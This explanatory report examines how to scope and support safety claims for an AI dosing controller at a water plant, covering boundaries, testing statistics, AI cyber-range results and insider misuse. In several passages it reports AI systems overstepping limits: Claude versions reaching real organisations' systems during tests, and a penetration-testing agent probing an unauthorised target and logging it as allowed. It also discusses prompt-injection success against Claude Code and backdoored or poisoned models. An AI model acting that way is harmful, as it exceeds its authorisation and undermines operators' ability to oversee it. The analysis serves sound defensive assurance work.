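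The model version is a boundary in the same sense. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful format for recording it, called the "system-in-context". This description states what is inside the assured boundary, what counts as environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change during the period of the claim. An ordinary network diagram has no place for the last of these.

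The worked example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. The system boundary includes the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, the monitoring of the code it writes, and changes to the robots that help them withstand harmful code. The base model as Google supplies it is part of the environment, so RobotCorp vouches only for its own configured copy, not Gemini in general.

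Barrett and colleagues define a configuration as the model version, the "scaffold" (the surrounding software that lets the model act) and the permissions. The claim lasts three months. If any part of the configuration changes during that time, the agent may not add code to the product until RobotCorp has validated the new configuration. The water plant could use the same definition. A vendor who leaves the model unchanged but lets it request doses of up to 2.5 mg/L has changed the permissions, and therefore the system that the assessor tested.

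This definition doesn't cover every case. The team itself worries about an agent becoming more capable as it grows familiar with the code and its reviewers, without any change that would trigger a new validation. The equivalent problem at the water plant is drift, in which conditions change while the configuration stays fixed.

Barrett and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if a safety argument can be made to hold "only by narrowing the system boundary". In their trial, they couldn't make a case for the agent as they first framed it. The case became feasible once they widened the system to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings, where they could add more controls. A wider boundary takes more work, but it lets the assessor count protections that are separate from the AI.

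Barrett and colleagues also tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5, about the risk of the model covertly working against its users. It was a poor fit, partly because it assumed the oversight that exists inside Google, which RobotCorp could not buy along with the model. A waterworks could easily make the same mistake by relying on a vendor's safety report, for example if the vendor's engineers had watched the controller around the clock at the pilot site. They want AI developers to state such conditions of use explicitly, as suppliers of certified safety components already do.

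All this comes from a paper exercise in which four people, with a small support team, spent twelve weeks on an invented company. They had no evidence yet that the new controls would work. The exercise shows that assessors can fill in the format, but I don't think anyone has tested whether doing so prevents accidents.

### Failures that start upstream and spread

A hypothetical electricity-grid scenario from Thapa and colleagues crosses the boundary twice. A transmission operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to help with incidents and maintenance planning. The assistant retrieves information from engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories. An attacker compromises one of these sources, or a model update, before the information reaches the operator's systems.

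During an incident, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. The person on duty is short of time and accepts it. The action alters protection settings or assumptions about power dispatch, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems even though no single component has failed. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment.

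An assessor who tested the assistant with clean manuals would have passed it, and the test would have been accurate. But the cause, a compromised manual, was upstream of the tested system, and much of the damage was downstream. An assessor working back from the harm could have found the manual, but only if they had counted stress on the neighbouring grid as a harm.

Failures can also spread through a shared model or service, because one upstream compromise can reach every operator that depends on it at once. Suppose the water plant's vendor also supplies the waterworks in the next town, and the plant's emergency plan is to pipe in water from there. The plan works only if the two works don't fail together. A single bad training run could cause both to fail, even though each plant's boundary drawing might show no problem. The assessor should ask the vendor who else receives models from the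 same training process.

The evidence for cascades of this kind is thin. Thapa and colleagues assigned only 23 of the 226 sources in their review to the spread of failures between systems, compared with 157 to new attack and defence capabilities. They attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of observing such cascades, and caution that the counts don't measure how often events occur. Research test beds also tend to model a single bounded system, so they would rarely show a failure spreading beyond it. Shared dependence is worth asking the vendor about, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability that it will lead to a cascade.

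### Checking the drawing against the plant

Plants change over decades, and their drawings often aren't updated to match. UK NCSC (2025), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, advises operators to build a "definitive record", an accurate view of the OT system that they update with every change. It recommends starting with the systems that matter most, those with many outside connections, and those where a third party can change the configuration or control the process. The water plant's controller meets the third criterion, which is enough to include it among the systems to record first.

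The operator checks the system drawing against several sources. Design documents show what the builders intended, and long-serving staff may remember changes that nobody wrote down. Passive monitoring observes network traffic without adding to it, and can reveal connections missing from the drawing. Active scanning, which sends queries to devices, finds more but can freeze or crash old equipment, so it needs testing first. For each discrepancy, the operator finds out whether somebody planned the change.

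If an AI system updates itself periodically, passive monitoring should run for at least one full retraining cycle. A week of monitoring at the water plant could easily miss a model that arrives once a month. Monitoring will also miss anything that bypasses the monitored network. In this example, an engineer who walks round the plant finds a mobile modem that is not on any drawing. The vendor fitted it in the controller's cabinet during installation for remote support.

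Testers can also be wrong about the boundary of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that versions of the company's AI model, Claude, had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. Before testing an industrial controller on a supposedly isolated rig, an assessor should check the rig's connections.

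### The example plant's boundary

The assessor at the water plant has finished the trace and found the modem. The controller is running the model the vendor delivered on 1 March, and the next one is due on 1 April.

| Item | How it can affect the dose | Place | Owner of the assumption, or reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing pump | Delivers the chlorine | Inside | – |
| PLC, flow meter and chlorine sensor | A wrong reading produces a wrong pump speed | Inside | – |
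| Controller with the March model | Chooses the dose | Inside | – |
| Sensor calibration | A sensor that reads low causes an overdose | Outside, assumed | Shift supervisor calibrates it weekly |
| Chlorine solution | Half the strength gives half the dose | Outside, assumed | Stores manager tests each delivery |
| Vendor's modem | Lets vendor engineers change settings | Outside, assumed | Maintenance manager keeps it unplugged except during approved work |
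| Installation of new models | Replaces the March model | Outside, assumed | Process engineer installs nothing before 1 April |
| Historian records | Altered records shape later models | Outside, unexamined | The contract covered control equipment only |
| Vendor's training server and staff | A bad training run produces a bad model | Outside, unexamined | The vendor has not given permission |
| Twelve people with control access | Can change the dose directly | Outside, unexamined | Nobody has reviewed what each person can do |

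With the boundary drawn this way, "the controller is safe" becomes something like: "With the March model, and at flows between 900 and 1,100 cubic metres an hour, the controller keeps the dose between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L until 1 April, provided that the four assumptions hold. We did not examine how the vendor trains its models, who can alter the training records, or what the twelve people with control access can do." The statement no longer covers the controller once the vendor's next model goes live on 1 April, even though the cabinet, screens and vendor stay the same.

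Even the March claim is weaker than it appears, because the March model came from the same unexamined server. The assessor knows how the model behaved in tests but not what went into it.

Bringing retraining inside the boundary would allow the much stronger claim that every model the vendor releases to this plant over the next year will keep the dose within the limits. To support that claim, the assessor would need evidence about how the vendor selects and checks records, who can start a training run, and which tests can block a release. The vendor may refuse to provide this evidence, or charge more for it than the waterworks wants to pay.

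As a middle course, the process engineer could test each new model on a fixed set of recorded conditions before installing it, and keep the old model running if the new one fails. Retraining would stay outside the boundary, but the claim could cover the plant's acceptance test, which the assessor can examine without the vendor's permission. The test could still miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

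The waterworks could also stop retraining and keep the March model. The claim could then last beyond April for as long as its conditions held. But the model would not reflect any change in the water after March, so the assessor would have to replace the end date with a limit on how far the measured conditions may drift.

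## Unknown attack paths: what testing can and cannot show

Testers can prove that a route to a harmful dose exists by following it to the end, but they can't rule out other routes. An assessor can sometimes estimate how much a search missed, but the estimate applies only to attackers who behave like the testers, and it goes out of date quickly. In December 2026, a British government institute reported that two AI models had broken into a test network that the institute had expected to withstand every model released that year.

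### Known flaws, zero-days and ordinary features

An attack path the assessor missed may depend on a flaw that others already knew about. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs. The attackers searched for controllers that ran outdated software and were reachable from the internet, as ITPro reports in *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*. An assessor can find most known flaws by checking the plant's equipment against public catalogues, so an exclusion for "unknown attacks" shouldn't cover those flaws.

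The catalogues have gaps. Securin, a security company, investigated 236 suppliers of equipment to water facilities. According to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*, the company found 20 flaws that attackers had already exploited but were missing from the US government's official list.

Testers cannot look up a zero-day in a catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Attacks using zero-days have reached industrial equipment at least twice. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, used four Windows zero-days to reach the Siemens PLCs that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In 2017, the attackers behind the Triton malware exploited a zero-day in a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which are there to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. Stuxnet's zero-days were in the computers around the PLCs, so an assessor who tested only the PLCs would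 not have found them.

An attack path may also need no flaw. More than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days in July 2026, and TechRadar reports that the attackers got in without exploiting a conventional software flaw. Many exposed controllers connect through mobile modems that contractors installed, sometimes without documenting them, much like the modem in the example plant's cabinet. The path through the plant's historian is subtler, because every feature it uses has a legitimate purpose and there is nothing to patch.

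Only poor data exist on how common each kind is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories* reports figures published in November 2026 by Armadin, a company that runs AI-driven attacks against its clients' live systems. Among the critical weaknesses that no vendor advisory could have revealed, 67% were defects in software the clients wrote themselves, 24% came from how clients set up other companies' products, and 9% were zero-days. The figures concern enterprise IT, not industrial plants, and Armadin did not disclose how many organisations or findings they cover.

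How many of these critical weaknesses count as zero-days depends on the definition. Armadin seems to use the term only for flaws in vendors' products, but it usually means any flaw unknown to whoever could fix it. Clients who wrote defective programs could fix them and presumably didn't know about the defects, so by the usual definition most of the 67% were zero-days too. Excluding "zero-day attacks" would have removed 9% of the critical weaknesses under Armadin's apparent definition, or about three-quarters under the usual one.

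### What each kind of search finds

No single method covers all three kinds of path:

| Method | What people do | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Go through drawings, settings and data flows with the people who run the plant | Harmful combinations of ordinary features | Errors in code; anything missing from the drawings |
| Scanning | Compare software versions and settings with lists of known problems | Known unpatched flaws, default passwords | Zero-days; misuse of normal features |
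| Fuzzing | Feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes | Memory errors in code that reads network traffic | Valid commands with harmful effects |
| Penetration test | Try to reach a stated harm, as an attacker would | Paths that join several weaknesses | Whatever the team lacked the time or ideas to try |
| AI-assisted search | Direct AI agents to read code and test their suspicions | Memory errors, cheaply and in bulk | Errors of logic and design |

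At the water plant, a design review could find the historian path in an afternoon, while a fuzzer could run for a year without finding it. A fuzzer also can't flag 3 mg/L of chlorine as too high unless somebody defines that level as a failure.

Design review depends on knowing which systems are connected. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a 2026 SANS Institute survey of industrial organisations about AI. In the survey, 26% of the AI deployments in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. The AI platform provider, the cloud host and the automation vendor each know their own part, but none of them documents whether the combined system can send a command. A reviewer at a plant where this is unknown has to establish it before looking for subtler attack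 paths.

Scanners usually rate flaws one at a time, which can make a dangerous combination look harmless. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mentions two companies that saw the model combine low-severity bugs into a high-severity attack. Plant operators who leave a dozen minor findings unfixed therefore need a reason to think they can't be combined into a serious attack.

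The best recent evidence on AI-assisted search for flaws in industrial products comes from Forescout, another security company. Its researchers tested what generally available AI models could find on a small budget. They examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the networking software that manufacturers build into industrial controllers, medical devices and many other products. Scanners flagged suspicious code, AI agents checked whether an attacker could reach it, and the system then tried to trigger the problem in running software. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) reports the results.

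The team confirmed 99 flaws, of which 66 were new. Automated analysis took about 10 hours and human validation about 80, excluding the work of building the system. An earlier, somewhat larger investigation took roughly nine months of manual code analysis. The AI models cost at most about $2,300. Human validation was still important because fewer than a third of the 312 candidate flaws were real.

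Forescout also tested the system on 82 known flaws, and it found only 33 (40%). It did best on memory errors and poorly on faults of logic or design, such as values that should be random but are predictable. Inspection cost about six times as much without source code. An assessor who writes "an AI-assisted search found no flaws in the PLC" should also state what share of known flaws the same tool finds in similar software.

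The same problem exists at a higher level, in control software. Playtech's *Un agent AI a găsit patru vulnerabilități în software-ul care controlează acceleratoare* reports that an AI agent took under four hours to find four flaws, one of them critical, in EPICS, an open-source toolkit for industrial and scientific control systems. About 90 major projects and facilities use EPICS, including the ITER fusion reactor. A fixed version is available. Old code can also contain unknown flaws. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that when Microsoft's researchers used an AI tool to audit parts of the Linux kernel, the 59 bugs they reported were over eight years old on average.

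AI agents can also run whole penetration tests. Researchers usually score these agents by whether they break in. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) argues that this leaves out three things a client needs to know: whether the reported findings are true, whether the agent stayed within its authorised targets, and whether anyone can check afterwards what it did. The paper proposes enforcing these requirements in the software around the model rather than requesting them in a prompt. When dos Santos gave their own tool a main target outside its authorisation, the tool examined it anyway and logged the action as allowed. On a live plant that could be dangerous. The log matters just as much when an agent finds nothing, because without it nobody can tell whether the search was thorough or stalled in the first hour.

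### Ten attempts without success

Suppose testers make ten independent attempts to push the water plant's dose above 1.5 mg/L, and all ten fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failed attempts are therefore compatible with a 26% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who also gets ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 consecutive failed attempts, and an attacker with a hundred attempts at 1% each would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

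The bound assumes that the attempts were independent. If the ten attempts were two ideas tried five times each, and every repeat was bound to end like the first try, the testers have two results instead of ten, and the bound is 78%. A test report should therefore state the number of distinct approaches as well as the number of attempts.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. For example, ten failed attempts to get past the controller's login don't limit the chance that an attack through the historian would succeed.

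### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for flaws. Say one team finds 18 flaws in the water plant's control software and another, working separately, finds 15, with 9 in common. The second team found 9 of the first team's 18, or half. If it finds half of all flaws, its 15 are half of the total:

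18 × 15 ÷ 9 = 30

Together the teams found 24 different flaws (18 + 15 − 9), so about 6 remain. With numbers this small, any total from 24 to about 37 is plausible.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the flaws the first team found than any others. That is rarely true, because some flaws are easier to find and both teams will find those. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If the software contains 20 more flaws that neither team's tools can detect, the teams' counts don't change, and the estimate is still 30 when the true number is 50. The problem is worse when the teams use similar tools. Several research teams independently found the same ten-year-old flaw in nginx, a widely used web server, but such overlap may reflect what everyone is currently searching for rather than how few flaws remain.

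The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the PLC and the other on the operator screens, they might find only one flaw in common, and the formula would give 270.

Forescout's results show how messy real data are. If the AI system is treated as one team (99 flaws) and the list of known flaws as the other (82), with 33 in common, the estimated total is 246, against 148 found. But only seven of the ten stacks had been in the earlier investigation, which pushes the estimate up, and Forescout wrote its scanning rules from the records of earlier investigations, which pushes it down. The estimate is probably useful only as a reason to doubt that the 148 flaws found are all there are.

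### The chance that the next test finds something new

I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a third estimate during the Second World War. It needs only one team. Suppose a fuzzer runs against the PLC's network interface for 500 hours and causes 11 different crashes. Seven of them recur in many separate hours. The other four each occur in one hour only, and in four different hours. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hour brings a new crash is the number seen once, divided by the number of hours:

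4 ÷ 500 = 0.8%

To see why, suppose that one of the 500 hours, picked at random, hasn't happened yet. It would produce a new crash only if it contains one that occurs in no other hour, as four of the 500 do.

This estimate helps testers decide when to stop, because it shows what another day of the same work is likely to find. But an attacker who rents 500 machines can do 500 hours of fuzzing in one hour, and at these rates could expect to find a few new crashes in that time. The estimate also ignores severity, so the next crash might be a nuisance or might give an attacker control of the pump. And if every crash had occurred at least twice, the formula would return zero, even though new crashes would still be possible.

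It also applies only to this fuzzer, with these starting inputs, on this version of the PLC's software. With a better fuzzer, the count starts again from zero. Fuzzing companies and AI developers keep releasing better tools, which attackers can use too.

### Attackers who adapt

All three estimates treat past tests as a sample of future attempts, but real attackers adapt. Someone who fails at the login will try something else and reuse any way in that they find. A path that random attempts would hit once in ten thousand tries works nearly every time for an attacker who knows about it, so the average success rate of random attempts doesn't predict how often that attacker will succeed.

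The two-team estimate fails for a related reason. If the waterworks fixes the 24 flaws the teams found, the only flaws left are those both teams missed. An attacker with the same tools can run them first, confirm that the easy flaws are gone, and spend the rest of the budget searching where the teams didn't look. An attacker can defeat the Good–Turing estimate just by changing the search method.

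A case from August 2026 shows how large the gap can be, though it concerns a coding assistant rather than an industrial plant. In tests that Anthropic commissioned of its Claude Code, an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed a targeted attack that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). If the firm's 720 attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario all tend to end the same way, the effective number of attempts is nearer 72 and the bound is about 4%. Both calculations are valid, but neither bound applied to Rehberger's attack because it wasn't among the 72 scenarios.

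The estimates are still somewhat useful against attackers who don't adapt. In the SANS survey, 39% of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of internet-exposed OT devices, and the attacks from a crude program that tries the same list on every device it finds are fairly close to a random sample. Testers can also use the estimates to compare two versions of a controller under an identical test.

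When an attacker can adapt, it makes more sense to let the testers adapt too. They can read the design documents, change their approach whenever something fails, and report how much effort they spent. A report of ten days' work by two such testers doesn't give a probability, but it does show how hard they tried, which is also roughly what the attacker-strength classes in certification schemes measure.

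### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published the clearest series of results on how far AI attackers can get on their own. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

| Result published (2026) | Range | Successes | Main conditions |
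|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| April | Cooling Tower: operational technology | Claude Mythos Preview: none | No active defenders |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | No defenders; attacker starts inside |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | No defenders; attacker starts inside |
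| December | Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Automated defences only; attacker starts further inside than intended |

AISI's April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is a good example of how to write up a failed attack. It states that the model could not complete the Cooling Tower range, but adds that this "does not necessarily show that the model is bad" at attacking OT, because the model got stuck on the IT sections and so hardly tested the industrial part. The researchers give the budget, 100 million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers measure AI use), and say they would expect more progress with a larger one. They also name what the ranges lack, including active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms.

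Readers can use all of those details. The equivalent for the water plant might be the following, though many reports would omit the second sentence: "The testers did not change the dose. This does not show that the PLC is hard to attack, because they spent all ten days trying to get past the router."

AISI's caution was justified, because the result held for only about a month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for that success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Epoch AI gives the other models' results on the range as 0 of 10. With so few attempts, a single true rate of 15% would fit both 0 of 10 and 3 of 10 reasonably well, so the scores alone don't prove that the newer version was better at this range. But a plant owner needs to know whether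 any model could solve it, and the three completions prove that one could.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had given selected organisations the stronger version on 7 April, while some early tests used an internal checkpoint, a snapshot from earlier in development. AISI's first result therefore seems to have described a weaker model than the one those organisations were already using. An assessor who tests a vendor's pre-release controller likewise risks reporting results that do not apply to the released version.

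Then came Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building this network with the security company SpecterOps, the NCSC helped to review its security architecture, and nobody planted a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both of these OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, with no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. (Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, by the same arithmetic as before.)

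AISI attached many conditions, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network had automated protection but no security team to detect and respond to intrusions. Some standard Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the goal was narrow. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. AISI calls this "assumed compromise" in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

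So the result shows what these models can do once they are partly inside a network that nobody is watching. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or could evade a capable security team. Zero Energy also had no PLCs. The result is relevant to the water plant mainly through the office network, though that is where the April model got stuck in Cooling Tower.

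The test conditions may also understate what the models can do. AISI regards its results as a minimum and says that better surrounding software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks unaided.

According to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*, the experts missed the router configuration error and had not identified a complete route to the goal. The network was small, new and designed for security, and some of the best-qualified people in the country had reviewed it. A waterworks assessor with a few days and a thirty-year-old plant shouldn't expect a design review to do better.

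In September, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risk, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had beaten AISI's hardened range. The two groups may well mean different things by "hardened", so the findings don't necessarily conflict. But a reader who took the September result to mean that hardened networks were safe from this model would have been wrong by December.

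### How quickly a result goes out of date

AISI also tracks the length of tasks a model can complete by itself 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, on a set of narrow cyber tasks and with a small token budget.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, growth at the February rate is

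2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

or almost sixfold, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. A 16-minute task becomes one of about 94 minutes. Over a single month the growth is only 16%, so a claim that expires with each retrained model is much less exposed than a one-year certificate.

Suppose the water plant's testers spend twenty expert days without finding an attack path, and AI models can currently complete tasks that take an expert one day. Going from one day to twenty takes 4.3 doublings, or about 20 months at the February rate. By this very crude estimate, an attacker could then match the testers' whole effort with a single automated run. Many shorter runs in parallel may find the same path sooner.

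These figures are uncertain. Only six tasks in AISI's set would take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those have timings from real people. Depending on which model is left out, the February estimate of the doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which means roughly five- to eightfold growth a year. AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction. Results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

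Most of the evidence since February points to faster growth. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. No newer doubling time seems to have appeared by early December 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, from that month, still gives doubling times of eight months and under five months, and adds that the strongest models since then are improving even faster. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, on the Romanian site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that progress was still faster than forecast.

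The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely to be out of date. The same caution should apply to penetration tests from that period, even if the plant has not changed since.

### Defenders have the same tools

The trend may be less bad for the waterworks than all this suggests. An attacker can no longer use a flaw that a vendor has found and fixed, and vendors are finding many. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given some companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Part of the rise probably comes from higher spending on the search rather than a better model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing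 for it in under three weeks.

There are also signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws can run low. The code library curl is one of the most heavily audited, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners when they tried Claude Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. This doesn't prove that curl has no serious flaws left, since the scanners may all miss the same kinds. But it's about as strong as negative evidence gets, because several different tools had searched the code thoroughly and the last one found almost nothing.

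Plants are in a weaker position than curl. A fix helps only once somebody installs it. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, but a waterworks may have to wait for a planned shutdown. One vendor in Armadin's data took almost four months just to issue an advisory. Some equipment will never get a fix. TechRadar reports that 42% of the flaws found across US water equipment have none, and in one of Forescout's cases the manufacturer had gone out of business. For devices like these, making flaws easier to find helps the attacker more than the owner, who learns about the flaw but can only isolate or replace the device.

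Staffing is another constraint. Respondents to the SANS survey said the main limits on using AI for their own defence were a lack of AI skills or resources and doubts about whether they could trust the technology.

Defenders may have a slight time advantage, at least for new equipment from an active vendor. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the leading models by four to six months. Haigh therefore expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027. A PLC vendor that searches its own code with the best available model today, and gets the patches into plants by spring, would be ahead of attackers who rely on open models, but not ahead of a government with its own model.

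The waterworks can close the historian path only by deciding who may edit the records and having someone check the edits before the vendor trains on them. Patching doesn't help because the path involves no coding error.

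## Misuse by people with authorised access

An assessor can find out what each person is able to do alone, who else has to agree, and how soon access ends when somebody leaves, even though no assessor can predict which employee will misuse a password. An assurance statement that excludes "insiders" leaves out all of this information. The word is also ambiguous, and in three of the four cases described below, people could reasonably disagree about whether the exclusion applied.

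### Who counts as an insider

At least five kinds of people could make a harmful change at the water plant with a valid login:

| Person | What happens | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | An operator with a grievance raises the dose on a night shift | What one person can change alone |
| Careless insider | An engineer who means to enter 1.0 mg/L enters 10 | Whether the controller rejects absurd values |
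| Coerced insider | A criminal threatens an operator's family unless the dose goes up | Whether the criminal would need to threaten a second person too |
| Former insider | An engineer who left in January logs in with a password nobody has changed | Whether leavers' accounts still work |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | A thief tricks an operator into revealing a password and logs in as that operator | Whether logging in takes more than a password |

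CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, including people who left years ago and contractors who were never on the payroll. It also counts accidents, such as mistyping an email address, as insider threats. This broad definition helps a security manager avoid overlooking anyone, but an assurance claim that excludes insiders leaves out everyone it covers. Under this definition, the claim also excludes typing errors, which are among the first things a safety assessment of a dosing system should consider.

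On a narrow reading, insiders are only people who deliberately misuse access they still hold. The former engineer and the thief would then be outsiders, and the statement would cover them. If the assessor meant the broad sense and the waterworks assumed the narrow one, they would probably discover the misunderstanding only after an incident.

### What an access control decides

Access control involves two checks. Authentication checks that the person logging in has the password, card or code for an account, and authorisation checks that the account has permission for the requested action. If both checks pass, the PLC carries out the command, regardless of why the person sent it.

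Suppose a burst main lets dirty water into the pipes, and an operator raises the dose to 2 mg/L in response. A month later the same operator sends the same command out of spite, using the same account and permission. The plant could refuse every dose above 1.5 mg/L, but then nobody could respond to the burst main. Any permission wide enough for emergencies leaves room for some misuse, so the plant needs another source of information to tell the two commands apart, such as a colleague who knows whether a main has burst.

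Stolen passwords make insider misuse even harder to identify. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, the security chief at the software company SailPoint, says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

### Four cases from official records

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Engineers first blamed installation errors, but the cause was Vitek Boden, who had spent about two years as site supervisor for the contractor that installed the radio-controlled system. He had resigned in December 1999, and the council had then refused to hire him. According to Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*,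 he drove around the area at least 46 times with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's own control computers, sending commands that appeared to come from a pumping station. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. The appeal court set aside six of his convictions but upheld his two-year prison sentence, according to Queensland Judgments.

Boden never worked for the council and had no authorised access by the time of the attacks, so an exclusion for "misuse by employees" or "misuse by authorised users" would not have covered them. An exclusion for "insiders" in CISA's sense would have covered them, and Abrams and Weiss call Boden the "ultimate insider". But he exploited a radio network that accepted commands from anyone with the right equipment and software. An assessor could have found that weakness by inspecting the network, without knowing anything about Boden.

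In the second case, on 27 March 2019, a former employee of a rural water district in Kansas used a phone to connect to the plant's remote-desktop software, then shut down the treatment process and turned off a filter. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) found that staff shared the login details and that nobody had changed them when the employee left. The utility said the attack did not affect customers' water. Security Affairs reported that the former employee, Wyatt Travnichek, later pleaded guilty.

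Idaho National Laboratory counted 56 possible signs of the intrusion before the shutdown and rated 48 as relatively easy to notice. It also thought that staff were unlikely to have flagged the login as malicious, because several people used the same account. The 56 signs are therefore better read as a list of what the plant's systems might have recorded than as missed chances. The valid credentials would be a poor excuse for leaving this case out of an assessment under an exclusion for "authorised users", because checking whether the password changes when people leave takes a morning.

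A third case shows that removing access can trigger damage. Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as the power management firm Eaton. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access, Lu planted code that crashed servers and wrote a "kill switch" to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says that the switch activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put Lu on leave, and affected thousands of users worldwide. An earlier release, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio's *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*, says it activated on his termination. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced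 him to four years in prison that August.

Lu attacked a corporate network rather than a plant's controls, but an engineer who writes the scripts for retraining a model could insert similar code. An insider exclusion would apply to Lu under any definition, since he had legitimate access when he wrote the code. Promptly removing access would have stopped the Kansas attack, but removing Lu's access triggered his code.

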